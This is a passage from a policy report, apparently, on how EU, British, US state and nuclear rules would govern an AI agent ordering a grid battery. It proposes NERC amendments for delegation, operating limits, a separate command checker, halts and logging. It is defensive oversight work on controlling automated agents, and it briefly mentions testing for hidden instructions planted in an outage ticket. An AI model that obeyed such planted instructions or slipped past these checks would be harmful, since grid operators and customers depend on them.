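The EU's cyber security code for cross-border electricity, Regulation 2024/1366, came into force in June 2024 and applies in stages. It classifies companies by how much a cyber attack on them could disrupt electricity flows between countries, and sets stricter controls for those where the disruption could be greatest. Like the CIP standards, it deals mainly with attackers and compromised systems. The AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements cover some of what it leaves out.

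A European company could therefore need to comply with all three laws for a single order to a battery. The guideline makes the order binding, the cyber code covers the security of the computers and links, and the AI Act governs the agent's design and supervision. Different authorities may enforce these laws, and none of the three requires a neighbouring grid company to review the agent before it starts operating.

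### Britain's guidance

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. It recommends that companies make senior staff accountable for AI, assess risks in proportion to the possible harm, and ensure staff have the skills to oversee it. The guidance is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, so a company cannot be fined merely for ignoring it.

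The binding rules are in companies' licences, industry codes and general law. A company that breaches a licence condition can face a penalty of up to 10 percent of its turnover, whether an AI agent or an employee caused the breach. Ofgem could use the guidance to judge whether the company had taken reasonable care, so having followed it would help the company.

In Britain, the National Energy System Operator, a publicly owned company, balances the system and issues orders to power plants under the Grid Code. The code gives the power to instruct plants to the operator as a company and allows electronic instructions. This resembles the company reading of NERC's standards. A company that had offered to charge its battery at a certain price would have to do so once the offer was accepted, and would have little reason to ask whether a person or a program had accepted it.

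Ofgem can revise its guidance faster than NERC can revise a standard, and companies can adapt the guidance to very different uses of AI. But a battery owner can't get a firm answer from it on how to respond to an unusual signal, and an inspector who finds an untested agent has to find a separate rule that the agent's owner has broken.

### Montana and California

Montana's Right to Compute Act, in force since 2025, mainly limits the state's power to restrict private computing. Where an AI system controls critical infrastructure in whole or in part, the Act also requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

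The Act requires the policy only after deployment, so the agent can start sending commands before the policy exists. An early version of the bill would have required a way to return the infrastructure to human control, but the final version does not. The Act sets no penalty for failing to write the policy. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance, so a registered entity could argue that its CIP plans are enough.

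California's SB 833 went much further. It would have required human overseers to monitor AI systems in real time and generally approve each action before the system carried it out, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB833* (2025). The state Senate passed it 37 to 0. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) records a 15 to 0 vote for the bill in the Assembly's privacy committee.

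Though strict, the bill would have covered little of the grid. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) explains that the bill's "operators" were state agencies. These could have included the state water department, which runs large hydropower plants, but not privately owned utilities. The California grid operator, a nonprofit corporation, would probably have been excluded too.

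SB 833 stalled in the Assembly in 2025 and did not become law. CalMatters' bill tracker, *SB 833* (2025), lists it as held in committee after a hearing on August 13, 2026. By then its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, had introduced a second bill, SB 1011. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, reports that SB 1011 would require human oversight when a utility uses AI in its electricity or gas infrastructure, with people involved in high-risk decisions. The bill's outcome is worth checking for anyone dealing with a Californian utility, because it was aimed at the companies SB 833 left out.

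### The battery order under each regime

The table applies each regime to the original battery order, which no person approved. The two nuclear rows treat the battery's controls as if they had the same legal status as a reactor's.

| Regime | Who may command | May the agent act alone? | What the company must show first | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear, older rules | Licensed operators | No, unless the NRC has accepted it as automatic plant equipment | That the plant stays safe with the equipment in use | Civil penalty, or loss of the plant's or operator's licence |
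| US nuclear, Part 53 | Licensed operators, though outside signals may change output | Yes, if the battery's side can refuse an unsafe demand | That the refusal works immediately | As above |
| European Union | The transmission system operator | Probably, with effective human oversight if the agent is high-risk | From December 2027, the provider's own assessment of a high-risk system | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
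| Great Britain | The national system operator | No AI-specific rule forbids it | Nothing specific to AI | Up to 10 percent of turnover for a licence breach, none under the guidance |
| Montana | The Act does not specify | Yes | Nothing, since the risk policy comes after deployment | None in the Act |
| California, SB 833 (not law) | A state agency, with a human overseer's approval | Generally no | That an oversight mechanism was in place | None, because the bill failed |

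Only the older nuclear rules and SB 833 would normally stop the order before it reached the battery. Part 53 would let it through and rely on the battery's controller to reject it if it was unsafe for the battery.

### What would work on the bulk grid

Part 53's check at the receiving end would transfer most easily. It works at the speed of the equipment and applies whether a person, a fixed program or an AI agent sent the command. A battery's controller could reject a command that would drain the battery too far or change its output too quickly. TOP-001 already allows equipment limits as a reason to refuse a command.

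But a plant's controls can check only the plant's own condition. The battery's controller would detect no problem with an order to charge at 50 MW, even if that order overloaded a line 100 kilometres away. The greatest danger at a reactor is usually inside the plant that receives the demand, whereas on the grid it may be to a third company's equipment. Someone who can see the wider network therefore also has to check the order's effect on it.

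Reserving the controls for licensed people would be harder to transfer to the grid. A reactor has one licensed owner, one site and a defined set of controls. On the grid, the balancing authority, the transmission operator, the battery's owner and automatic generation control can each change the same battery's output. A general ban on unlicensed commands would need many exceptions, including for relays and dispatch software. It would also be unworkable at the rate machines issue commands, as SB 833's approval rule would have been.

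A shorter list of actions reserved for certified operators is more plausible. Few people would object if only a certified operator could disconnect a city district to relieve a slow-moving overload. The objection to requiring an operator is stronger for fast faults such as those in the 2025 Iberian blackout, so the list would have to allow automatic responses that engineers had already studied.

Nuclear rules also have a safe default that the grid lacks. When a reactor's automatic protection is in doubt, the reactor can be shut down, although its fuel still needs cooling. Disconnecting a power plant from the grid may protect the plant but worsen a shortage, as at San Onofre in 2011. The AI Act's requirement for a stop that leaves the system in a safe state is difficult to meet for the same reason. Stopping the battery agent does not return the battery to discharging at 100 MW. Someone has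 to decide whether it should, and another company may have to carry out that decision.

The most useful feature of the European rules is that they place duties on the provider. The developer of a model can correct a fault for every company that uses it, whereas NERC can only penalise each user in turn. Imposing similar duties in the US would probably take an act of Congress, since section 215 does not bind a developer that only sells software. A test based on the consequences of failure would be easier to adopt, because the CIP standards already use one in their 15-minute test.

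PRC-012's review by a reliability coordinator suits a network with many owners better than self-assessment by the provider. A provider can test an agent on standard networks, but whether a 150 MW order is safe depends on which lines are out of service and what neighbouring systems are doing that day. PRC-012's four-month timetable would be slow for a provider that updates its model every few weeks, unless the coordinator reviewed only the limits on the agent's commands and let the provider change the model within them.

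## Which amendments would close the gaps, and how they could be made

A clearer definition would tell battery owners whether an agent's order is binding, and a testing requirement would give auditors a rule to enforce when they find an untested agent. Neither change would apply to a home-battery company that is not on NERC's register, so anyone drafting a rule for AI agents has to choose a legal instrument as well as the wording.

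### Choosing an instrument

| Instrument | Binding force | Whom it reaches | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance guidance | None of its own, since it explains existing duties | Registered entities | Months |
| NERC alert | Companies must answer Level 2 and 3 alerts, but an alert is not a standard | Registered entities | Weeks to months |
| Changed glossary definition | Full, once FERC approves it and it takes effect | Every company whose standards use the term | A year or more |
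| New requirement or standard | Full, once FERC approves it and it takes effect | Companies registered for the functions it names | A year or more to write, then up to about three years to take effect |
| FERC directive | Binds NERC to file a standard | Companies that the resulting standard covers | 5½ and 18 months to file in two recent cases, then FERC's review |
| Tariff terms | Full, for companies that use the tariff | Market participants in one region, registered or not | Months |
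| Legislation | Full | Anyone the law names, including AI developers | Often years |

Guidance suits questions that the standards leave to each company. NERC could explain, for example, that relieving overloads stays on a company's PER-005 training list after an agent takes over the work. But guidance could not make an agent's order binding, because a plant could still point to the words "by operating personnel" in the definition of Operating Instruction.

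NERC could use an alert to ask every transmission operator and balancing authority which software sends commands without approval, what equipment that software controls and what limits apply. The answers would help NERC find out how many agents exist and whether a mandatory rule is urgent.

Changing a definition affects every standard that uses the term, which saves work but means a careless change could cause problems in several standards. If "Operating Instruction" were redefined to include every automatic signal, a plant might have to treat 21,600 routine adjustments a day as binding orders.

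FERC can speed up a standard by ordering NERC to file one under section 215(d)(5) and setting a deadline. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC five and a half months to file the first standards on data centres and other computational loads, and let it file the rest later.

A directive on AI agents would probably take longer, because NERC had already started on computational loads before FERC's order. NERC had filed its plan with FERC in March, and the teams drafting the standards and the registration criteria already had meetings planned for the week of the order (American Public Power Association, 2026). FERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather* (2023), which gave NERC 18 months to produce a standard, may be a better guide to the timeline.

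FERC would also need a reason to act. It justified the computational-load order partly by citing several disturbances that NERC had documented. There is no comparable public record for AI agents on the North American grid, but the answers to an alert could supply evidence.

Even after NERC files a standard, companies may have years to comply. FERC ordered new standards for solar, wind and battery plants in 2023 and wants all of them in force "well in advance of 2030", according to MRO (2026), the regional enforcement body for much of the central United States. But FERC can approve a standard before its text is perfect. According to MRO's account of Order No. 907, FERC approved a standard on network monitoring in June 2025 and, in the same order, told NERC to extend it to more systems.

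Tariffs offer a faster route in some regions. On June 18, 2026, FERC gave six regional grid operators 60 days to justify or reform their terms for large loads, according to American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection*. FERC could use the same power to change the market terms for aggregators. A tariff might require a company that controls 500 MW of home batteries to spread a charging command over ten minutes, so that demand rises by 50 MW a minute instead of all at once.

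This route also leaves gaps. Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* (2026) points out that the June orders impose nothing on utilities outside the regional operators' territories. A tariff also cannot bind an aggregator that never uses the market. FERC would meet resistance if it reached further into local networks. Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* notes that states have historically regulated the connection of retail customers' loads, and that FERC had never before asserted jurisdiction over it.

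Legislation is the clearest way to put duties on a developer that only sells a model, but it is also the least predictable. Congress took eight years to act on proposals for mandatory reliability standards, and did so only after the 2003 blackout.

### NERC's new drafting process

Anyone may ask NERC to write or change a standard. Under the process described in NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), the proposer submits a Standard Authorization Request with a technical justification that covers benefits, costs and alternatives. NERC's Standards Committee can accept the request, return it for more work, reject it or delay it. If the committee accepts it, the public has 30 days to comment, and a drafting team may revise the request before it starts drafting the standard.

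NERC tried to speed up this process in 2023. It shortened the comment periods for later drafts and let teams skip the final ballot if at least 85 percent of the vote already favoured the text. Its staff found only modest time savings.

The 2023 changes also gave NERC's board the power to order a new standard on its own initiative. An older power lets the board complete a standard that FERC has ordered if the industry fails to agree on one. The board first used the older power in 2024, once for standards on inverter-based plants and once for standards on generators in cold weather. A FERC directive on AI agents would therefore set a deadline and also let the board finish the standard if companies voted it down.

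A larger reform of how NERC develops standards is under way. NERC's board accepted a task force's recommendations in February 2026. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) lists twice-yearly reviews of proposals, pools of experts for drafting, simpler ballots and a faster path for urgent projects. NERC took comments on the necessary rule changes from May 18 to June 17.

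Under the new process, anyone proposing a standard for AI agents would have to persuade NERC's technical committee early that the risk is real and urgent. A proposal that just missed one review could wait about six months for the next, unless it qualified for the faster path.

Utilities have objected to parts of the reform. Curry's *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* describes fears that a faster process will produce standards that soon need correcting. Voting would also move from a large pool of voters to a body of about 24. If a two-thirds majority still applied and all 24 members had equal votes, nine could block a standard.

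Customers already have little say in votes on reliability standards. NERC reported in 2025 that the two voting groups for electricity users were chronically short of members. Many of the companies that vote would have to pay to prevent the agent failures that would cut off those users' power.

### What official bodies have discussed

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to test AI before relying on it, keep people responsible for important decisions and plan for it to fail safely. They do not settle the authority question, and because the guidance is voluntary, NERC cannot penalise a company for ignoring it.

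The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in any industry. *AI for the Grid*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington policy institute), proposes that NIST adapt this framework to grid tasks such as forecasting demand and detecting faults. NIST would work with FERC, the Department of Energy and industry to agree on how to validate an AI tool's performance.

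CSIS also recommends human oversight of critical decisions, trials on simulated copies of the grid, and backup systems in case the AI fails. A NERC standard could make a NIST test method mandatory by citing it. The standard would have to cite a fixed version, or NIST could change companies' legal duties by revising the method, without a NERC ballot or FERC's approval.

FERC's annual reliability conference on October 21, 2026, focused on large loads, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). Christopher Pilong of PJM told the commissioners that grid operators need data centres to respond to operating instructions as reliably as power plants do. Requiring this would increase the number of companies that must follow such instructions, but it would not settle whether software may issue them. FERC gave the public 30 days to respond in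 writing (*Post-Technical Conference Comments*, 2026).

Five days after the conference, the National Academies opened a workshop on AI in the electricity system. The National Academies' announcement, *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026), includes agentic AI in its list of tools and describes safe and reliable integration as essential to responsible use. The workshop could inform a future rule but has no power to make one.

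### Eight possible obligations

No official body has proposed the package of amendments below. It would apply to any automated system that sends commands without a person approving each one, with exceptions for established controls such as relays.

| Obligation | Standard to amend | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person delegates authority in writing | TOP-001 and IRO-001 | An agent gains control through a permission or time-out that nobody reviewed | Staff time |
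| Operating envelope | TOP-001 | The agent acts in conditions that nobody studied | Engineering studies, and some useful actions forgone |
| Limits on size and rate | TOP-001, with a regional cap in IRO-001 | Small errors add up before anyone notices | Slower response to large problems |
| Separate check of each command | TOP-010, on real-time data and analysis | An authorised agent sends an unsafe order | A second program and its upkeep |
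| Tested halt and safe fallback | TOP-001, with training under PER-005 | Bad commands continue, or a sudden stop causes a new problem | Regular drills, and staff who can take over |
| Approval before service and after model changes | A new standard modelled on PRC-012, plus CIP-010 | An update changes the agent's decisions unnoticed | Reviewers' time, and delay |
| Identification of machine-issued commands, and a right to query them | The Operating Instruction definition and COM-002 | A plant cannot tell whether it must obey | Changes to data links at both ends |
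| Logs and incident reports | TOP-001 and EOP-004 | Investigators cannot find the cause, and other companies repeat the mistake | Storage and reporting time |

### Delegation by a named person

A written delegation would record the moment at which a company decided to let software act alone. It would also restore something that disappeared with PER-001, an explicit right for the operator on duty to overrule the system. The following wording is an illustration only:

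A requirement added to TOP-001 could read: "Before an automated system issues commands that no person approves individually, the Transmission Operator or Balancing Authority shall have a named employee with authority over Real-time operations sign a written delegation. The delegation shall identify the system, the equipment it may command and the conditions in which it may act; limit the size, rate and total effect of its commands; specify what the equipment does after a halt; and expire within 12 months. Any System Operator on duty may halt the system without further approval. The entity remains responsible for every command. This requirement does not apply to protective relays, automatic generation control, market dispatch or Remedial Action Schemes whose logic the entity has fixed and documented."

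The final condition, that the logic be fixed and documented, prevents a vendor from placing an agent inside the software for automatic generation control and claiming the exception. IRO-001 would need a matching requirement for reliability coordinators.

The signature lets an auditor find out who accepted the risk, and the expiry date makes the company reconsider whether the limits still fit the grid. Companies could object that they already answer for their software, so the signature only gives them an employee to blame. That is a real risk if a manager signs without the power to refuse. The draft reduces it by requiring the signer to have authority over operations and by keeping the company responsible for compliance.

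### An operating envelope with limits on size and rate

The main objection to an envelope is that it could make the agent unnecessary. If engineers must foresee every situation, a conventional scheme might work just as well.

But an envelope can limit the agent's actions without determining which one it takes. If an agent may cut the output of any of five batteries by up to 50 MW each, it has a very large number of combinations to choose from. As with a single battery, planners checking for overloaded lines need to study only the extremes, where each battery is either unchanged or cut by the full 50 MW. That gives 2⁵, or 32, cases for each condition of the network. Voltage and stability need separate studies.

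The envelope should also limit how much change the agent can make in a given period. NERC does not need to set one national limit, since a safe limit for a large balancing authority could be dangerous for a small one. Each company could calculate its own limits from the exposure formula, using detection and halt times measured in its own simulator.

A limit on how many megawatts an agent may move could stop a correct response partway. If relieving an overloaded line requires moving 250 MW and the agent may move only 100 MW, the other 150 MW must wait for an operator. That delay is acceptable when the operator has minutes to decide. For faster faults, the company would still need a conventional automatic scheme, and the agent's limit would not apply to it.

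Individual limits would not stop several companies' agents from reacting to the same forecast at once. An amendment to IRO-001 could let the reliability coordinator see every delegation in its area and lower the limits when the total becomes dangerous.

### A separate check, a halt and a fallback

Before a command leaves the control system, separate software would check it against the envelope and simulate its effect on the grid. A company would still have reason to use an agent, because finding a remedy is usually harder than checking one. An agent may have to search thousands of combinations, while the checker simulates only the command it receives.

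The check would take five seconds if the software tested 500 possible failures at 10 milliseconds each. That delay would hardly matter for the original battery order, since no line had failed.

Because the agent and the checker may rely on the same bad data, the requirement should set a maximum age for measurements and make the checker compare important readings with data from another source. These checks would reliably catch outdated readings and sometimes catch a faulty sensor.

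If the checker blocks several commands in a row, the control system should halt the agent. A halt can be dangerous on a grid that depends on the agent, so a company would have to choose a fallback for each piece of equipment beforehand, such as holding its last approved output, returning gradually to its schedule or waiting for an operator. It would then practise the halt in a simulator and test the real link during a quiet period.

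Those drills take staff time, and the company must keep enough trained people to do the agent's work. A company that cannot meet both demands has reason to give the agent less authority, because it would have no workable plan for the agent's failure.

### Approval that survives model updates

If every model update needed a four-month review like the one in PRC-012, a company might have to keep running an old model after its developer had fixed a dangerous fault. The coordinator could avoid this by approving the envelope, the checker and the fallback once. A new model inside the same limits would then need only the company's own tests and a notice to the coordinator. Suppose the company tests the old and new models on 500 stored grid situations, and the models issue different commands in 40. Once engineers have confirmed that the stored situations include rare and dangerous conditions, they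 can concentrate on those 40. A wider envelope, a new tool or a new kind of trigger would need the coordinator's approval again.

CIP-010 would need a matching change so that companies record the model file, the standing instructions and the version of any cloud-hosted model. If a vendor refused to keep the version fixed or to disclose it, its agent could only advise.

The amount of scrutiny could also depend on the possible harm. Al-Refai and colleagues take the graded certification used in aviation and car safety engineering as a pattern for AI agents in critical systems. On the grid, an agent that controls one small battery might need only the company's own assessment, while one that can switch major lines would need the coordinator's approval. PRC-012 already makes a similar allowance for schemes with limited impact.

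### Marking the command and answering questions about it

NERC could settle whether an agent's commands are Operating Instructions by adding one sentence that excludes any command no person approved. Plant operators would then know that the standards do not require them to follow such commands, and companies could still agree by contract to do so. But the transmission operator could no longer give binding orders as fast as its software allows, because a person would have to approve each one first.

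Another approach would make the order binding only within a delegation that the recipient already knows about. The following definition is also an illustration:

As an illustration, an Operating Instruction could be defined as a Real-time command to change or preserve the state, status, output, or input of part of the Bulk Electric System, if either (a) operating personnel responsible for Real-time operation issue the command or approve that particular command, or (b) an automated system issues the command within a current written delegation and identifies it as machine-issued, and the recipient has received the delegation's limits. Discussions of options and routine signals from automatic generation control or market dispatch would not be Operating Instructions.

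Part (b) would let the battery's owner program its controller with the same limits. If the delegation allows a cut of 50 MW and a signal calls for 150 MW, the controller could reject the signal without putting the owner in breach, and the owner would not have to guess what happened in another company's control room.

Owners may still dislike having to obey a program that could be wrong. COM-002 could give them a right to query the order and require the sender to put a System Operator on the line within, say, two minutes. If the command was inside the limits, the plant would carry it out before querying it, so that urgent orders weren't delayed, unless one of TOP-001's existing exceptions applied.

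An agent can issue commands so quickly that plants' queries about them could overwhelm the control room. If plants queried 1 percent of 2,400 commands an hour, an operator would receive a call every two and a half minutes. Each query should therefore cover a series of related commands, and a high number of queries should itself prompt a review of the agent.

The cost of marking commands as machine-issued depends on the data link. Some older links may have no spare field for the mark. Companies could instead give the agent its own channel or account, which would also keep its commands from being logged under an operator's name.

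### Logs and reports of near misses

Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. An agent that sends 2,400 commands an hour sends about 21 million a year. At 50 kilobytes for each command and its main inputs, that comes to roughly one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Keeping a full copy of the grid data for every command would take far more space, so companies could store full copies only for unusual or blocked commands.

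TOP-001 could specify what the log contains and require companies to keep it for at least two years. EOP-004 could require companies to report emergency halts and wrong commands above a set size, even if no customer lost power. At present, a company might not have to report that an agent wrongly moved 150 MW if an operator reversed it in time.

The strongest objection is that companies will record fewer mistakes if reporting them can lead to a penalty. US aviation has faced the same problem. NASA collects confidential safety reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that someone reports promptly. NERC could treat near misses the same way, except when a company ignored a known fault or altered its records.

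### The case for rules that do not mention AI

A regulator could accept all these safeguards and still decide against a separate standard for AI, because technology-neutral rules tend to last longer. NERC's definition of a Remedial Action Scheme does not depend on the hardware, so engineers can apply it to a neural network that its drafters never considered. But the CIP standards refer to physical devices, and NERC has spent years trying to fit virtual machines and cloud services into them.

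A rule for AI would also have to define AI. The same order to a battery might come from a language model, a small neural network or a conventional optimisation program. If the rule covered only the first two, a vendor could avoid it by switching to the third without reducing the danger. An AI-specific rule would probably not have covered the program that seriously harmed Southwest Power Pool's monitoring by switching off its alarms.

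Anyone drafting a standard now would also have to guess which failures matter most, because few North American companies are known to let agents issue commands. Developers would release several generations of models before the standard took effect, so a test that seemed demanding during the first ballot could be trivial by the compliance date.

Premature rules could also keep less safe methods in use. In its 2024 comments to the Department of Energy, NERC supported wider use of new technology and listed voltage, stability and power flow control among AI's possible applications. It suggested AI could adapt protection settings to changing conditions, which people now do, and help less experienced operators perform senior operators' tasks. Requiring human approval for every AI action would prevent some of these uses. It would also preserve the kind of manual delay that proved too long in Spain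 in 2025.

Delay also has an economic cost. CSIS puts the cost of congestion on US transmission lines at more than $20 billion a year. If an AI tool could cut that by 1 percent, a rule that delayed the tool by two years would cost $400 million. CSIS also cites an international survey in which only 23 percent of grid operators used AI in daily operations such as forecasting demand, while 70 percent used it for planning and managing equipment.

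These are good reasons to avoid a ban on particular models, a national limit in megawatts or a fixed test that every agent must pass, but weaker reasons to leave the standards unchanged, because the present text is not neutral. The definition of Operating Instruction refers to personnel, and the remote access rules in CIP-005 refer to a person. A neutral approach would set duties that apply to a command regardless of what produced it.

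Clear rules might speed adoption. The US government's AI Action Plan, as CSIS quotes it, attributes slow adoption partly to "a complex regulatory landscape" and partly to a lack of clear governance and risk standards. A utility's lawyers may approve an agent sooner if they know what evidence an auditor will accept.

It is better to base the rule on what the system does. Both pieces of sample wording therefore refer to "an automated system" rather than AI. NERC could put advice about language models, such as how to test for hidden instructions in an outage ticket, in guidance that it can revise quickly.

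It could also phase in the obligations. The delegation, identification and logging requirements cost relatively little and would produce evidence about how agents behave. Formal approval by a coordinator costs more and could wait for that evidence, unless companies' answers to an alert showed that they were already giving agents wide control. FERC took a similar approach to computational loads, asking for near-term measures first while leaving room to refine them.

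### The battery order under the amended rules

In the case of the 150 MW order, suppose the battery connects at 138 kilovolts. The transmission operator's head of operations has signed a delegation, and the reliability coordinator has approved its limits. The agent may cut the battery's output by up to 50 MW in any hour if the loss of one line would overload another. The measurements it uses must be less than ten seconds old. The battery's owner has a copy of these limits and has programmed them into the battery's controller.

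The agent finds the threatened line and proposes its original order, to move the battery from discharging 100 MW to charging at 50 MW.

| Time from finding the problem | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 second | The control system blocks the 150 MW order because it exceeds the limit |
| 2 seconds | The agent proposes a cut of 50 MW |
| 7 seconds | The checker finishes its simulations and releases the smaller order, marked as machine-issued |
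| 8 seconds | The battery starts to reduce its output to 50 MW, and the balancing authority receives a notice |
| 10 seconds | The operator sees what the agent has done and a proposal for the other 100 MW |
| 40 seconds | The operator finishes checking the proposal and approves or rejects it |

The 50 MW order is an Operating Instruction under part (b) of the sample definition, so the battery's owner must comply unless an exception applies. If the operator approves the other 100 MW, that order is binding under part (a). Before approving it, the operator can ask the balancing authority whether other plants can replace the lost power. The transmission operator is responsible for both orders.

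Now suppose the line is not at risk and the agent has used a measurement that is 90 seconds old. The checker rejects the order because of the measurement's age, and the battery keeps discharging at 100 MW. The log records the attempt. If the agent keeps trying, the control system halts it and the operator takes over its work.

A faulty sensor that sends fresh but false readings is harder to catch. If the checker has no second source that contradicts the sensor, the agent may cut 50 MW unnecessarily. For the balancing authority in the earlier examples, that would lower frequency by about 0.002 hertz, a third of the effect of the original order. The cut might still overload another line, but the checker would have simulated that risk with whatever good data it had. The battery's owner can call a System Operator about the order, and the company must report the mistake if it exceeds the EOP-004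 threshold.

The amended standards do not require a check or a halt if an unregistered company sends the same 150 MW command to 30,000 home batteries. No transmission operator has delegated authority to that company's agent. Any protection would have to come from a market tariff, a state rule or the company's own limits.
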